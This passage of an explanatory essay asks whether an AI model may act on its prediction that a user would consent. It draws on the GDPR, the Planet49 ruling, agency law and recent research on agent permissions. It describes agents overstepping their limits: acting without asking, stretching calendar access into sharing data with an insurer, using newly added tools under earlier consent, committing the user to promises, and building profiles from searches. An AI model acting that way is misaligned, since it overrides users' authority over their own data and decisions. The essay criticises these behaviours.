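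This seems to give the right answer about the passport. If Ana's model is perfect and reflects what she cares about, sending the copy doesn't go against her values. But the assistant has still made a decision that was hers, when she was available to make it herself. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove that wrong, though it may be small, and it is smaller than the wrong of sending the passport of someone who would have refused.

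The cases in which prediction suffices have several things in common:

- Nobody can ask the person in time, or asking would be as much of a disturbance as the act. (One can't ask a sleeping passenger whether to wake her.)
- Waiting would leave her worse off by her own standards.
- The act is for her benefit and goes no further than it needs to.
- She hasn't refused it or said that she wants to decide.

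Small favours between friends are a partial exception. The charger's owner may be in the next room, and waiting for her would do little harm. But friends have usually let each other do such things before, which comes close to actual permission, and she can easily take the charger back. Ana's assistant can apply the same conditions even when its model is certain:

| Situation | Can Ana be asked? | Cost of waiting | What the assistant should do |
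|---|---|---|---|
| At night, the airline cancels her flight and offers a free, cancellable seat on the next one | Not before the seat goes | She misses her talk | Take the seat and tell her |
| The hotel wants her passport while she is at her desk | Yes | Ten seconds | Ask |
| A fare she would like expires during her meeting | No | €40 | Let it go, because she wants to see every purchase first |
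| A travel site offers a newsletter she would enjoy | Yes | Almost nothing | Ask, or ignore it |

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a prediction that a person would consent does not count as consent. According to a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), the EU body that oversees consistent application of the regulation, consent requires a clear affirmative action, so silence or inactivity is not enough. An organisation that wants a person's data must first tell her who it is, what data it wants, what it will use them for, and that she can withdraw her consent.

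The leading case concerns Planet49, a German company that ran promotional games online. Its website had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies, small files that would help the company's partners advertise to visitors. Users had to untick it to refuse (Etteldorf, 2019, *Users must actively consent to cookies*). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent (*Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent*, 2019). The court's judgment (2019) also requires websites to tell users how long cookies operate and whether third parties can access them.

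Some of Planet49's users would no doubt have ticked an empty box, but their leaving a pre-ticked one alone didn't show which users those were. A prediction that Ana would agree has the same defect, and is arguably worse, because the website at least showed people a box they could untick.

People must also be able to withdraw consent at any time. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, says withdrawing must be as simple as consenting, and that what an organisation did before the withdrawal remains legal. Ana could object to a prediction, but it is hard to see how she could withdraw it, because the model might go on predicting that she would agree.

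Consent isn't the only legal ground for using personal data. For example, if the law requires the hotel to record passport details, the hotel doesn't need her consent to record them. But that requirement doesn't establish that her assistant had permission to send them.

Agency law covers this kind of question when the assistant is a person. The person an agent acts for is called the principal, and in common-law countries the agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has said or done to convey it. The agent has to interpret this sensibly, which takes some prediction. If Ana tells a human assistant to book a hotel, he can assume that he may give the hotel her name. But being sure she would like a second trip doesn't authorize him to book one. If he books it anyway, she can approve it afterwards, which usually makes it binding, or refuse. She can also end his authority by telling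 him. However, someone who hadn't heard of the change and reasonably relied on her earlier signs that he acted for her may still be able to hold her to a deal.

Software generally isn't a legal person, so these rules apply to it mostly by analogy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) defends the analogy, arguing that when Ana sends an AI agent to a website she is entitled to use, the agent exercises her entitlement and doesn't need its own. This holds only within the scope and purposes she has authorised. If the agent also copied pages to train its provider's models, it would violate its relationship with Ana and commit a wrong.

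On these principles, Ana's assistant can use predictions to interpret her instructions, rank hotels and fill in a form for her to approve. It can also refuse optional cookies that it expects her to dislike, since refusing doesn't share any more of her data. But it shouldn't click "I agree" for her, or buy something outside her instructions, only because it predicts she would.

### Forms of overreach

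Overreach means acting on a prediction beyond what the person has authorised or the evidence covers. The simplest form is acting when the assistant could have asked. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as the consent inference problem, the question of whether a person has implicitly consented when a robot infers her goals and acts without being asked. By the argument above, she has consented only if she did something to show it. For example, a guest can agree to more wine by holding out her glass to a waiter, but not by just looking thirsty.

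Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, built a travel-booking agent that shows how default settings can encourage this. For a weekend trip, the agent searched for flights, held a hotel room, bought a non-refundable ticket and sent the user's passport details to the airline. The platform also started tracking fares and signed her up for a newsletter. When the platform treated its own default settings as her consent, four of these six actions went ahead without her approval. In the researchers' alternative, the agent asked before doing anything she hadn't explicitly allowed, and didn't act if she couldn't answer. This is a sensible default, but it would have lost Ana the free seat the airline offered at night. She would need to allow such rebookings in advance, or her developers would need to add an exception for emergencies.

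An assistant can also extend a permission to a new domain. Suppose Ana lets the assistant read her calendar to find free dates. It notices a hospital appointment, correctly predicts that she would want health insurance for the trip, and sends her details to an insurer. She had given it access to the calendar but had asked only for dates. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

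An agent can gain new abilities after the user has given consent. In another of Kochar and colleagues' demonstrations, a user signed up for a productivity assistant with file access and web search. Six months later, an update added a tool for sending emails and another for tracking her behaviour. Without a check, the assistant could use both as if her original consent covered them. The researchers' version compared every tool with a record of the kinds she had accepted, and kept new kinds switched off until she decided whether to allow them.

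Accurate predictions may make this form of overreach harder to notice. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which 373 participants trusted a robot with tasks mainly because of its competence. The paper warns that people may delegate authority because a system seems competent, regardless of what they have consented to. If the assistant has picked forty good flights, Ana may not object when it starts choosing her insurance, even though she never authorized it to.

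Speaking for Ana to other people is a different problem, because it changes what they believe she has done. Suppose a conference organiser asks whether she will chair a session, and her digital twin replies in her name that she would be delighted. Even if the prediction is correct, the organiser now thinks Ana has made a promise, and if she declines next week, she will seem to have broken it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a related threat to autonomy, in which listeners believe a person made statements that were actually synthetic, and argues that traditional consent rules can't deal with it adequately. The twin could avoid most of the harm by writing under its own name and saying that Ana hasn't confirmed yet.

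Developers can also overreach earlier, by building the model from data that the person gave for another purpose. Kochar and colleagues ran eight ordinary web searches, including ones about a drug's side effects, food benefits and signs of anxiety. A classifier used the searches to build a profile of the user's health, money, housing, mental health and job status. In another demonstration, a user asked a writing tool to polish an email about a pay rise, and the tool recorded that she deleted a sentence about treatment costs and paused for 42 seconds over the salary. When the researchers turned on privacy controls, the systems kept none of this and the user got the same search results and the same email. The researchers constructed these examples, so the results show that such profiling is possible and unnecessary for the task, but not how common it is.

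Greater accuracy does not justify using private data of this kind without Ana's consent, even though the data might well improve a model of her. Developers could ask her which records the model may learn from. She might agree to share her bookings but not her searches, and accept somewhat worse predictions as a result.

### Withdrawing a permission from a chain of agents

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting of thirty specialists on the risks of AI agents, held in Valencia in March 2026. It points out that existing systems treat consent as a single event, while an agent's task may involve many steps and several other agents. In its example, an agent gives a restaurant the user's address but fails to get a table. The agent then tries another restaurant, but the first one keeps the address.

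They add that if the user withdraws her consent halfway through a task, other agents may carry on as though she hadn't, and some recipients may already have stored her data. Suppose Ana's assistant passes her booking to a travel company's agent, which passes it to the hotel's agent. Ana deals only with her own assistant and may not know that the others exist. If each agent passes on a withdrawal nine times in ten, it reaches the hotel 81 per cent of the time. Even then, the hotel already has a copy of her passport. The assistant may have correctly predicted that she would agree to the booking, but that doesn't help her get the copy back when she changes her mind.

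Kochar and colleagues propose controls for five aspects of an agent's work. For the Vienna trip, Ana might set them like this:

| What the control covers | Ana's setting |
|---|---|
| Presence | The agent doesn't run in the background |
| Collection | It collects only what the trip requires |
| Later use and sharing | Nobody uses her data for advertising or to train models |
| Persistence | The agent loses its access when the trip is over |
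| Autonomy | It may hold rooms, but must ask before sending documents |

In the researchers' prototypes, the agent attaches the user's preferences to each message it sends, so every recipient gets them along with the data. Existing protocols have no field for preferences, so the researchers put them in a general-purpose one. They found that this approach could work technically, often with little loss of usefulness.

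Recipients may not obey the preference. In a test with simulated requests to eight technology publishers, those that honoured it stopped logging the requests, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed. A user can inspect an agent that runs only on her own computer, but with a cloud service she has to trust the company. The preference also records only what she allowed when the message was sent, so withdrawing permission later takes another message. Expiry dates would help, because a permission set to end with the trip would lapse without one.

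Current products offer only some of these controls. Kochar and colleagues read the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies and found that 14 let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising, out of 29 to which that control applied. Only 6 of the 30 let users opt out of review by human staff. Companies stated the default for just 40 per cent of settings and actions, which makes it hard for users to know what they are presumed to have agreed to. The researchers didn't test whether the controls work.

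### Consenting in advance to being predicted

With a standing authorisation, Ana would agree in advance that the assistant may act on its predictions within limits, for example:

"On trips I have asked you to plan, you may spend up to €20 at a time if you are at least 95 per cent sure I would approve. You may accept free rebookings while I am asleep. Never send my passport without asking. Show me a list every Friday."

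This answers the main objection to acting on a prediction, because Ana has used her power to consent. Her instruction permits the purchases, and the model only determines which ones meet her conditions. She has also decided how much error to accept. If the assistant makes 200 such purchases a year and each has exactly a 95 per cent chance of her approval, she can expect about ten that she wouldn't have approved, at a cost of at most €200. This requires a calibrated model, and its developers should show her its record before she agrees. ConLeash also relies on limits the user has set, but it doesn't estimate what the user would approve within them.

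Such an instruction fits agency law well, since Ana has given the authority and can withdraw it, but it fits data protection law less well. Recital 32, an explanatory passage of the GDPR quoted on Deceptive Design's *GDPR Recital 32* page, allows people to consent by choosing technical settings and states that electronic requests shouldn't disrupt a service unnecessarily. Both points favour standing instructions. However, consent must also be informed, and Ana can't know today which company will ask for her data next year or why. It therefore seems doubtful that she could validly consent through a setting that accepts tracking from any site the model predicts she would accept. A setting that shares her arrival time with hotels she has booked, so that they can prepare her room, has a better chance of counting as valid consent.

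Researchers disagree about how much an agent should decide for its user. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes an agent that makes routine privacy choices from a profile of the user, passes unclear or risky cases to her, and lets her review its reasoning. Kochar and colleagues would let users sort tasks into levels by how sensitive, serious or reversible they are, and decide which levels the agent may handle alone. But they say an agent may not express preferences on the user's behalf, which Freiberger's agent appears to do. Their stricter rule is safer for accepting requests, at least until courts or regulators say more. Freiberger's proposal seems fine for refusing them, because a mistaken refusal is usually easy to reverse.

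Under a standing authorisation, the assistant still has to decide what the authorisation covers. Suppose it finds a €15 concert ticket in Vienna, and it isn't clear whether a concert is part of "the trip". If the assistant relied on a prediction that Ana would count it, it would be using the prediction to extend its own authority. It should ask her in such cases and add her answer to the instruction. Jenkins and colleagues accept that an agent could learn what a user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path, but they say nobody has settled where to set the threshold for asking.

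The authorisation's validity also depends on how and when Ana gave it. If the company switches it on by default, or she accepts it by reflex during setup, it has the same defect as Planet49's box. Even a careful instruction can go out of date as her preferences change, so it should expire after, say, six months unless she renews it. If she objects to a purchase before the assistant makes it, her objection should prevail, whatever probability the model assigns to her being pleased.

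If the assistant stays within her limits but buys something she doesn't want, she can't complain that it acted without permission. She can complain if the model was less accurate than its developers claimed, and the developers could agree to refund purchases she rejects on Friday's list. A refund wouldn't help with data the assistant has already shared, so her limits on sharing should be tighter than her limits on spending.

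Ana can authorise predictions only about herself. If a friend shares her hotel room, the assistant may be able to predict that he would send his passport too, but he hasn't agreed to let it decide for him. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents acting for several people need ways to negotiate and get the group's consent, and that it is still unclear whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who have never used the agent.
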